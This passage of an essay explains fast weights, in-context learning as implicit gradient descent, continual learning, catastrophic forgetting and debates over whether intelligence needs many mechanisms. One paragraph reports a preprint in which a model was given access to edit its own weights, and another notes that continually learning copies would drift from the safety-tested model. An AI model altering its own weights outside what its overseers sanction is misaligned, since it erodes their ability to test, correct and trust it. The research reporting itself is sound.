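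Suppose the network reads "c9" and "k8", and φ leaves the keys unchanged. The key for "c" is (1, 0) and its value is 9, while the key for "k" is (0, 1) and its value is 8. *F* starts as (0, 0), becomes (9, 0) after the first pair and (9, 8) after the second. A query for "c" is (1, 0), so the output is 9 × 1 + 8 × 0, or 9. *F* depends on the text the network reads, while the trained weights stay the same.

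If two keys overlap, their values interfere with each other. A key made of *d* numbers allows at most *d* keys that don't overlap at all, so a long text can overload the table. Schlag and colleagues therefore had the network look up what *F* already gives for a key and correct only the difference:

*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = *F*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + β<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *F*<sub>*i*−1</sub>φ(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>))φ(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>.

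The number β<sub>*i*</sub>, which the network also calculates from its input, sets how much of the difference to correct. Qwen3-Next, a language model that Alibaba released in 2025, uses a descendant of this rule in most of its layers. Those layers store and update an actual table of fast weights. A model with softmax attention keeps the individual keys and values instead, and no table of fixed size can fully replace them.

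Some researchers now treat several levels of learning as a normal feature of deep learning. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google propose Nested Learning, which represents a single model as a set of nested or parallel optimization problems.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

In-context learning is when a trained model improves at a task by using material in its input, with no change to its weights. Given several product reviews, each followed by a code letter for its tone, a model can often give the right letter for a new review. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability widely known in 2020.

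In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by a form of gradient descent, the standard training procedure for reducing errors step by step. They showed how to choose the weights of a linear attention layer so that its output matches the result of one such step. When they trained such a layer on many small regression problems, it behaved almost exactly like the one they had designed.

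Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a short derivation. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers (*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>), and the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. The initial prediction is ω<sub>0</sub>*x*, where ω<sub>0</sub> is some starting number. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes ω<sub>0</sub> to

ω<sub>1</sub> = ω<sub>0</sub> − ηΣ(ω<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)*x*<sub>*i*</sub>,

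where η is the size of the step. With suitable weights, the attention layer starts from ω<sub>0</sub>*x* and adds −η*xx*<sub>*i*</sub>(ω<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) for each pair in the prompt. The total is ω<sub>1</sub>*x*, the same prediction that gradient descent would give.

For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new *x* is 3, ω<sub>0</sub> = 0 and η = 0.2. Gradient descent gives ω<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer adds 0.2 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 1.2 for the first pair and 0.2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 4.8 for the second. The total is also 6, so the layer has applied the rule "multiply by 2" without storing ω<sub>1</sub>.

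This proves that attention can carry out a learning procedure, but the match with gradient descent depends on linear attention, a regression task and particular weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that even on such small problems, deeper transformers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the data between steps.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

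Dherin and colleagues also prove a result that holds for transformers in general. In a transformer, an ordinary network follows each attention layer and begins by multiplying its input by a table of trained weights, *W*. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for a token without some piece of context, and *a*′ the output with it. The context then has the same effect as leaving it out and adding the following to *W*:

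Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*<sup>T</sup>/‖*a*‖².

The symbol ‖*a*‖² means the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*, which must not be zero. This is the smallest of the many changes to *W* that would have the required effect. It is a table made by multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row. Dherin and colleagues note that researchers have changed individual facts in a language model by adding tables of this form to its weights.

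The formula is easiest to check when each quantity is a single number. If *W* is 2 and the context raises the input from 1 to 3, the output rises from 2 to 6. The formula gives Δ*W* = 2 × 2 × 1/1 = 4, which raises the weight to 6. With the original input of 1, the new weight also gives an output of 6.

As the example suggests, almost any change in a layer's input can be redescribed as a change in its weights. Dherin and colleagues call the new weights implicit because the computer never calculates them. The weight change is different for each token the model processes, although they also look at ways to approximate it with one fixed change. The formula holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network can't learn anything useful from a prompt, so the formula alone can't show that a trained model does.

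They also rewrite the effect of adding tokens one at a time as a series of gradient descent steps. Again they point out that this is partly algebra, because one can describe any series of additions to the weights as gradient descent on some suitably chosen measure of error. The informative part is the size and direction of each step, which depend on how much the new token changes the attention layer's output. They report that, in experiments with linear functions, these implicit changes closely follow the changes produced by training the weights on the same examples.

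### Evidence against the gradient-descent account

Real language models differ from the small models in these studies. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two methods produced different predictions, and changing the order of the examples affected them differently. If in-context learning were the same procedure as gradient descent, the order should affect both in the same way.

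The labels in a prompt's examples can also matter little. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that performance on many classification tasks barely fell. Gradient descent on random labels, by contrast, should teach a model to give random answers. The examples in the prompts apparently helped mainly by showing the kind of task, the texts to expect and the possible labels.

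But models don't always ignore the labels. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed them, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept the usual meanings. In-context learning therefore seems to combine recognizing a familiar task with learning a new rule, in proportions that depend on the model and the prompt.

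This evidence weakens the gradient-descent account but not the comparison with anapoiesis. Nikolić describes anapoiesis as rebuilding stored knowledge from a brief hint, which is much closer to recognizing a familiar task than to gradient descent. A model that is given a few labeled reviews and draws on what it has already learned about reviews resembles someone in the card-sorting test who reactivates a rule they already know.

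### Does in-context learning show the three signs?

Attention does fairly well on monitoring and acting, because it identifies which earlier tokens are relevant and changes what the rest of the network receives. It doesn't check the effect of that change within a single calculation, but language models write one token at a time and take their earlier output as input, so they can detect and correct mistakes in their own text.

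The trained weights also build a temporary store that shapes later responses, made up of keys and values or, with linear attention, a table of fast weights. This store lasts as long as the model keeps the text in its context. Nothing in the prompt changes the trained weights, which fits another of Nikolić's requirements, that passing events must not spoil general knowledge. However, the store can't work on its own even briefly, because the trained weights have to turn each new token into a query before the model can read from the store.

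Feedback from the environment is the hardest requirement to meet. When a model processes a fixed prompt, the calculation runs to the end without outside influence, like a reflex. Nikolić would count this as one level, however much attention rearranges the flow of information. The resemblance to Hebbian learning adds to this objection, because the basic fast-weight update stores an association whether or not it helps the model do its task. The corrected update responds to an error, but the model itself supplies the value it treats as correct.

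The case for a third level is much stronger for a model that acts and sees the results. A coding agent may write a program, run a test, read the error message and try another approach, all without changing its weights. Its training used errors in predicting text and other training signals, its change of approach depends on the test result, and its next command depends on the file it is working on. The test result and the file both arrive as text, but this doesn't disqualify them, because Nikolić allows levels to share a sensory channel in the variety preprint and says that one camera could inform two of them.

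A strict enough feedback requirement would also exclude some human thinking. People can do mental arithmetic with their eyes closed and get no feedback from the outside world until they give an answer. Nikolić allows for this in *Practopoiesis*, where anapoiesis can work on intermediate goals without immediate action. The same should apply to a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering.

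By these standards, the case for a third level is about as strong for a language model working as an agent as it is for a brain with neural adaptation. Both change how a fixed body of knowledge affects behavior within seconds, and both can respond to outside feedback. The case is weaker for a single pass over a fixed prompt.

### What follows from each answer

If in-context learning is a third level, deep learning already has what Nikolić says it lacks, and his conclusion about two-level systems does not apply to transformers. Stateful gates might still provide this third level better than attention does, but they would not be adding something entirely new.

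If in-context learning is not a third level of adaptation, language models are T2-agents with fixed connections. A two-level system of practical size can then do everything they can, so the performance of current models directly tests Nikolić's argument. He can't dismiss their successes as the result of fast adaptation, because on this view the models don't have it.

One possible response is that language models have a third level but that it has too little variety. In the preprint, Nikolić suggests that quickly changing one bit per neuron would be enough, or about 10<sup>11</sup> bits for a human brain. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, stores 163,840 numbers in its keys and values for each token. With its longest input of 131,072 tokens and 16 bits per number, that makes about 3.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits.

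This figure overstates the variety. The text determines all the stored numbers, so they can't contain more information than the text does, which is at most about 2.2 million bits. That still allows far more states than the 10<sup>10</sup> that Nikolić assigned to the fast-changing part of the brain.

He could also require the third level to work in a particular way, for example by opening and closing connections inside each unit. But the variety argument is only about the number of states and responses, so it gives no reason to prefer a gate in a cell membrane to a table of fast weights. To justify the requirement, he would need evidence that gated systems can do things transformers can't.

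## Learning that lasts after training ends

A deployed language model with fixed weights is much like H.M., the patient in the variety preprint who kept his old knowledge but could not form new long-term memories. Nikolić treats H.M.'s condition as a case of "freezing learning" and asks how many situations such a person could tell apart.

The comparison between H.M. and a model with frozen weights is loose, because H.M. could still learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although he didn't remember the earlier attempts. A model with frozen weights has no equivalent of this kind of learning. H.M. also lost some memories from the years before his operation, while freezing a model's weights removes nothing it has learned.

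In other ways, a language model is less limited than H.M. He forgot new information within minutes if something distracted him, but a language model can keep hundreds of thousands of words of exact text in its context. Developers can also start training again whenever they like, and they regularly do. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the successive versions this produces as a continual learning problem in their own right.

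The example also limits what we can conclude about a system's intelligence from its frozen weights. Nikolić assumes that H.M. understood sentences and scenes as other adults do. If so, a system can have enough variety for any given moment without lasting learning. But it would struggle to improve at a job over several months, which a machine that has to do every human job would need to do.

### Catastrophic forgetting

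Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because a network that learns something new tends to lose what it learned earlier. Suppose a tiny network estimates the bill in a café. It multiplies the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by another, then adds the results. Both weights start at 0.

The network's first task is to learn that a coffee and a cake together cost $5. Training raises both weights equally until each is 2.50. The second task is to learn that a coffee alone costs $4. Training now raises the coffee weight to 4 but leaves the cake weight at 2.50, because the order contains no cake. The network then predicts the second price correctly but predicts $6.50 for the first order instead of $5.

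Weights of 4 and 1 would give the right price for both orders, so the network has enough storage. It forgets because each adjustment reduces only the error on the current example. If training alternates between the two orders, the coffee weight rises and the cake weight falls until both prices are right.

The loss of earlier learning can be sudden and severe in large networks, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The idea goes back to work by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, which *CLaaS* (2026) cites. Making a network larger doesn't by itself solve the problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes experiments in which forgetting got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, though today's largest models are far bigger.

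The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training examples in with the new ones. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tests it on a 2-billion-parameter model trained in stages to manage computing resources. On one series of tasks, the model trained without replay ended up no better than a program that copied the answer from the most similar training example. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting, and the model performed almost as well as one trained on all the stages at once. But replay requires keeping old data, which privacy rules or storage costs may prevent.

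Some methods reduce forgetting without old data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to damage in the numbers a model uses to score each token as a possible next token, mainly for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in all seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The change didn't impair the new learning. In one test with Korean text, combining it with replay of old data removed about 80% of the forgetting.

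These results count against Nikolić's view that a two-level agent must overwrite its old rules whenever its situation changes. Ordinary training can keep both the old and new rules if it revisits the old ones or protects the weights that matter to them.

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn. In a 2024 paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-classification tasks in a row. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units so that the network always has some fresh ones.

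Continual learning already works for some narrow tasks. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of Bosch data, a period in which the company introduced 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

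In September 2025, the company behind Cursor, a widely used code editor, said it was retraining its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is lasting learning from deployment, but it improves one shared model at one task and doesn't teach it about a particular user's work.

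### Learning at several speeds

Other researchers have added levels of learning between the slow training of a whole model and its response to a single input. The table compares four of these methods. Titans and Nested Learning come from Google, and SEAL is short for "self-adapting language models".

| Method | What changes | What drives the change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Some of the model's weights, or a small set added to them | Errors on practice tasks made from the current input | For each input or puzzle |
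| Titans | A small memory network inside the model | Errors in recalling what the model has just read | Continually while reading |
| Nested Learning | Several blocks of weights | Each block's own errors | At a different rate for each block |
| SEAL | A small set of added weights | Training material that the model writes for itself | For each new passage or puzzle |

Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training for images in 2020. Before classifying a photograph, their network trained to detect which way up the photograph was. This helped the network adjust to unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, without anyone labeling the photograph.

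In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied the idea to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. They briefly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on variations of those examples before it attempted each puzzle, and it solved 53% of a public test set. Accuracy was up to six times that of models without this step. The researchers discarded the changes after each puzzle, so the model adapted quickly to its situation, much as Nikolić wants from anapoiesis, but learned nothing lasting.

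Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues described at the end of 2024, extends the corrected fast-weight rule from a table to a small neural network. As the model processes its input, it updates this network to output the value that belongs with each key. Larger errors, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise, cause larger changes to the network's weights, and old contents gradually fade.

The researchers tested Titans by hiding an item in 16,000 tokens of text. The best version found it more than 95% of the time in all three variants of the test, while Mamba-2, another design with a fixed-size memory, scored below 6%. They also reported good results on texts of more than 2 million tokens, but the memory network normally starts afresh with each new text.

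Nested Learning updates different parts of a model at different rates, so that some hold recent material and others hold knowledge that has stayed useful for longer. Behrouz and colleagues built a language model called Hope this way. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged about 57% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 52% for a transformer of the same size. Titans also scored about 57%, so the extra update rates added little here. These tests measure general ability, so they can't show whether new knowledge lasts.

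*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) builds on Nested Learning by adding a separate phase for making memories permanent, in which a smaller version of the model trains a larger one. This moves knowledge from blocks that change often to blocks that change rarely. The paper reports favorable results on several kinds of tasks, including continual learning. The division resembles a common account of human memory, in which the hippocampus (much of which surgeons had removed from the patient H.M.) stores new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly.

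SEAL, a method from Adam Zweiger and colleagues, comes closest to letting a language model learn lastingly on its own initiative. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and then trains on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that improve its later answers. Answering questions without the passage in front of it, the model got 47% right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its performance on earlier passages declined as it studied new ones.

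A more direct approach is to let a model edit its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, graded practice problems and a programming workspace with training tools switched off. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model ended five of the eight sessions in the main series by withdrawing its edit. Each session started from the original weights, so gains could not build on one another.

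### Notes, files and retrieval

A model can also keep new information outside its weights. It might write notes to a file, or search a database and copy the relevant entries into its context. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that puts new facts into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The model's weights never change, so adding facts can't overwrite what it learned in training.

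External memory is especially good for facts that follow no pattern, which take up the most room in a network. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a gigabyte of random facts would fill about 2.2 billion parameters. A file can hold the same facts exactly in one gigabyte, and someone can correct or delete any fact without disturbing the rest. A model's weights therefore don't need to contain a customer's address or a team's recent decisions.

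This affects the variety argument. In the preprint, Nikolić says the problem would be trivial if an agent could load ready-made knowledge from elsewhere, as a computer does from its hard disk. He rules this out, saying that adaptive systems have no such store and must extract their knowledge from their surroundings. But an AI agent that takes notes on its work does have such a store, which it fills from its own experience. The size of its weights no longer limits how many arbitrary facts it can act on.

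Notes are less useful for skills. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description alone, even a perfect one, and a model that relies on notes to do a job has to find the right ones and work out what they imply every time. Notes can also be lost, much as knowledge in weights can. jc-aiwiki, an anonymous wiki, describes a case in which a model rewrote 18,000 tokens of accumulated notes as 122 tokens, and its accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%.

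*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much systems of this kind improve with experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an obscurely labelled database of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent learned is no longer correct.

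They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

For example, a system that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its entire history in its context, had the highest gain across six tasks, at 25.4%. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

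Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results varied by model. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 produced the same gain as the full history, about 20%, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad did slightly better than the full history. They didn't test any method that changes a model's weights, and the models they tested came out before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6. Newer models may use notes better. In a test based on the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5 benefited about three times as much from file-based memory as Claude Opus 4.8, according to jc-aiwiki.

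### A missing mechanism or an engineering problem?

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. He says deep learning methods need "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports that they are meant to do this without storing or replaying data, which rules out the standard remedy for forgetting.

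Yet Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The 2024 experiments don't show this, since they measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

Sutton's proposed design also has more levels of adaptation than ordinary deep learning. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains that the system would learn both its weights and a separate step size for each one, which controls how fast that weight changes. This adds a slow level beneath ordinary learning, whereas the level Nikolić says is missing works within about a second, so Sutton could be right about what deep learning lacks even if Nikolić is wrong.

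Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. SSI has revealed little about its solution. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that SSI had a model whose weights change while it reads, but Sutskever had said nothing about it.

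Staff at Anthropic have been more optimistic about existing methods. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Models might be able to learn on the job without changing their weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes this as the leading labs' bet. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model might instead keep six months of experience in its context. Someone who read full-time for six months at 250 words a minute would read about 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens. That is about 20 times a context of a million tokens, a large but not absurd gap.

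Patel himself doubts this will be enough. He argues that a context can't keep growing with everything a model learns from all its users, and that compressing experience into weights helps people generalize. He also points out that labs can train a model on thousands of copies of a coding problem but can't replay an election or the founding of a company, so a model has to learn such things from very few attempts. This argument seems stronger than his claim that people don't have separate temporary and permanent memory stores. H.M. could follow a conversation but not remember it the next day, which suggests that the two stores are separate.

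Douglas's prediction doesn't yet have clear support. In October 2026, Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework* that language models "remain largely static" after deployment. The experiments with SEAL and self-edited weights show that a general model can make a useful change to itself, but they don't show that it can make hundreds in a row that build on one another. But replay and better training procedures already prevent much of the forgetting, and Cursor's model keeps learning from its users. On present evidence, lasting learning looks more like a hard engineering problem than something deep learning can't do.

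Developers also have a reason to keep weights frozen even if they could safely let them change. In a 2026 machine learning conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan pointed out that many ways of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. If every customer's copy kept learning, the copy that passed the safety tests would soon differ from the ones people were using.

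## Does intelligence need many kinds of mechanism?

Some researchers think the gap in deep learning is a single missing ability, continual learning. An older and looser complaint is that intelligence needs many different mechanisms, and that deep learning has too few. The best-known version comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He described the mind as made up of many simple agents. Drinking a cup of tea, for example, takes separate agents for grasping, balancing, thirst and movement.

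### The case for many mechanisms

In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (Communications of the ACM), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis start from Minsky's remark. They point out that the brain has more than 150 distinct areas and hundreds or even thousands of types of neuron, and predict that any theory that reduces intelligence to one principle will fail.

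Their smallest example is the past tense of English verbs. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued from children's mistakes that people use two mechanisms to form it, a rule that adds "-ed" to regular verbs and an associative memory that supplies irregular forms such as "went". A child who says "goed" has applied the rule to a verb whose past tense should have come from memory.

Marcus also thinks that designers should build some mechanisms in. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as the product of four things: innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. He proposes ten things that an AI system might need from the start:

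- representations of objects
- structured, algebra-like representations
- operations over variables (such as "double *x*", whatever *x* is)
- the difference between a kind of thing and a particular one, such as dogs and Rex
- ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
- what an object can be used for
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across an image
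- weighing costs against benefits

In hindsight he thought he should have included time in the list. When he presented it in a 2017 debate, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

Marcus (2018) describes an experiment in *Deep Learning* that shows how built-in structure can affect what a network learns. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from their inputs to outputs, using only even numbers. When he gave them 15 (1111 in binary), they answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last output unit to switch on.

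A designer could fix this by making all the digits share the same weights, so that whatever the network learned about copying the other digits would also apply to the last one. Another fix would be to include odd numbers in the training data. Most of the dispute about built-in mechanisms is over which kind of fix works better for much harder problems.

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, thinks intelligence combines two kinds of abstraction. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls them value-centric and program-centric. Value-centric abstraction groups things by overall similarity, as when someone sorts the beetles in a garden into types. Program-centric abstraction matches different things that have exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job.

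Chollet's examples show that ordinary code and neural networks are each bad at some tasks the other does well. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length. A network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten. But a programmer who tried to recognize handwritten digits without machine learning might write thousands of lines of code and reach only 90% accuracy.

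He therefore wants to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so he would use a neural network to pick which ones to try first.

Part of his argument goes too far. He says that for most tasks, either no network of reasonable size would work or training could not find one that does, and he gives carrying digits in addition as an example of something networks represent poorly. But the threshold network described earlier carries digits perfectly with 128 units. The difficulty is getting training to find such a network, which is a serious but separate problem.

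David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist, makes a similar-sounding claim about research. In a 2023 interview with Bennie Mols, he called on the field to "let a thousand AIs bloom". He worried that deep learning was crowding out work on planning, symbolic reasoning and conflicts between agents with different values, and wanted public funders to support what companies neglect. This is good advice whenever nobody knows which method will work, even if the best one turns out to be a single uniform network.

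### Why Ashby's law doesn't settle the matter

Ashby's law concerns how many different responses a system can make, not how many kinds of mechanism produce them, so none of these claims follows from it. Engineers could build the 64-bit adder from one kind of logic gate, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Nine gates make each of the 64 columns, so 576 identical gates can produce all 3.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> sums.

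Marcus and Chollet are mainly concerned with how many examples a system needs before it gets new cases right. The law doesn't cover this, because a system that learned its responses from a trillion examples would satisfy it just as well as one that learned the same responses from two.

Applying the law to Danks's claim, with research problems as the disturbances and methods as the responses, would not settle the disagreement. The law would require many methods only if no method worked on many problems, which is what the two sides disagree about.

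People misunderstand each other about mechanisms because they count them at different levels. A computer made entirely of NAND gates can run a chess program, a spreadsheet and a weather forecast. It has one mechanism if we count kinds of gate and three if we count programs. So a system could need many mechanisms to be intelligent without needing a designer to supply them.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex?

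Both sides appeal to the human brain because it is the only known example of human-level intelligence that wasn't produced by training on text. In 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, consists of many copies of one processing unit, the column. On this view, an area's function depends on its connections. Mountcastle wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and cited a finding that narrow cylinders of cortex contain about 110 neurons regardless of which area they come from.

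Some experiments fit the idea. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on ferrets in which signals from the eyes had been rerouted at birth to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound. It developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see.

Many researchers still look for a common design in the cortex. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (2017) suggests that one circuit "underlies everything the neocortex does". *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024) reports a layered pattern of electrical activity across the primate cortex, and notes that almost all cortical areas have the same six layers with fairly minor variations.

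Mountcastle's own version has held up less well. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, writes that most neuroscientists would now dispute that the cortex is made of uniform columns. Researchers often could not find clear boundaries between columns, and some species perform the same functions without columns.

The cells also differ from place to place. *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* (2024) maps one type of neuron in the cortex of marmosets, which are small monkeys. Its density ranges from about 5,000 to 30,000 cells per cubic millimeter. Areas with more of these neurons also have a higher proportion of them, so overall crowding does not fully explain the difference.

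A weaker proposal drops the columns but keeps the shared wiring pattern, which researchers call the canonical microcircuit. *Whole-Brain Evaluation of Cortical Microconnectomes* (2023) describes local circuits as roughly similar across the cortex, with a distinct profile in each area. It is still an open question whether the pattern holds across species, according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026). The cortex currently seems best described as having a common plan with many local adjustments, which makes it more uniform than Minsky's society of agents but less so than a single repeated module.

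### Varied goals and thousands of cell types

Even if the cortex were uniform, it would be only part of the brain. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggest that the brain learns much as deep networks do, by adjusting itself to reduce a cost function, which is a measure of error. But they propose that different areas reduce different cost functions, that these functions change as a child grows, and that learning takes place inside specialized structures. For example, the thalamus may direct signals between areas, and the basal ganglia help to choose between actions.

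They give the example of learning to recognize faces. An infant's brain might begin with a crude built-in detector for two dots above a line. It would pick out faces well enough to train a better detector, which could then learn to read expressions. A general-purpose learning algorithm might never learn the right things in the right order.

Marblestone and colleagues present these as hypotheses to test. They expect that varied cost functions would let an animal learn the right things from little data, but that is no reason to think a more uniform system couldn't learn the same things from more data.

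Recent catalogues of brain cells make the variety look much greater. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorted mouse brain cells by which genes were active in them, into 34 classes, 338 subclasses and, at the finest level, 5,322 types. A survey of more than 3.3 million cells from three human brains, described in *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, found 31 main groups, which divide into many smaller ones.

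These numbers don't measure how many ways a brain processes information. The mouse brain has 34 kinds of cell or 5,322, depending on how finely one divides them, which is another case of Ashby's point that variety depends on the observer. Two types can express different genes but do much the same job in a circuit. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing atlases didn't combine data on the cells' gene expression, shapes and electrical behavior. Researchers need that combined data to model what the diversity does.

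Many of the neuron types also have little to do with intelligence in the usual sense. Yao and colleagues found that the lower part of the mouse brain has more types of neuron than the upper part, which includes the cortex, although those in the upper part differ more from one another. The lower part includes the hypothalamus, which regulates functions that a machine mostly doesn't need, such as hunger and body temperature.

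### Did intelligence need the variety, or did evolution leave it there?

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) makes the strongest biological case for built-in structure. Squirrels can jump between trees within months of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows and others dig simple ones, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. No learning algorithm could produce all these behaviors from a young animal's experience.

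Yet the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and specifying which neuron each one connects to would take about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in total. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. That is too small by a factor of about 600,000 (Zador rounds this up to at least a million). Genes must therefore contain general rules for wiring, and experience fills in the details.

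Zador suggests that this bottleneck may be useful because short rules are more likely to work in new situations. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They compressed the weights of trained artificial networks to a small fraction of their size. Networks rebuilt from the compressed description could do nearly as well as the originals before any further training. When the original task was complex, the rebuilt networks were also better at learning related tasks.

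This evidence supports built-in structure but not a long list of built-in mechanisms. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which also has to include instructions for building the rest of the body. The evidence is consistent with a common cortical circuit, and Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring.

Zador's account of why animals have so much innate behavior gives a further reason for doubt. In his example, two species end up equally capable, but one has 98% of its adult abilities at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. An AI system doesn't face this pressure, because its developers can train it for months before anyone relies on it and then copy the result.

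Evolution also has to modify animals that already work, so it can't redesign the brain from scratch. Some of the brain's variety may simply result from this history. Crows solve difficult problems without a six-layered cortex, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was probably something like a worm. The human brain's structures are evidently not the only ones that can support flexible behavior.

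Crows and octopuses have varied brains, and nobody has found an intelligent animal with a uniform one. We can't tell from biology alone whether intelligence requires this variety, because evolution never removed it.

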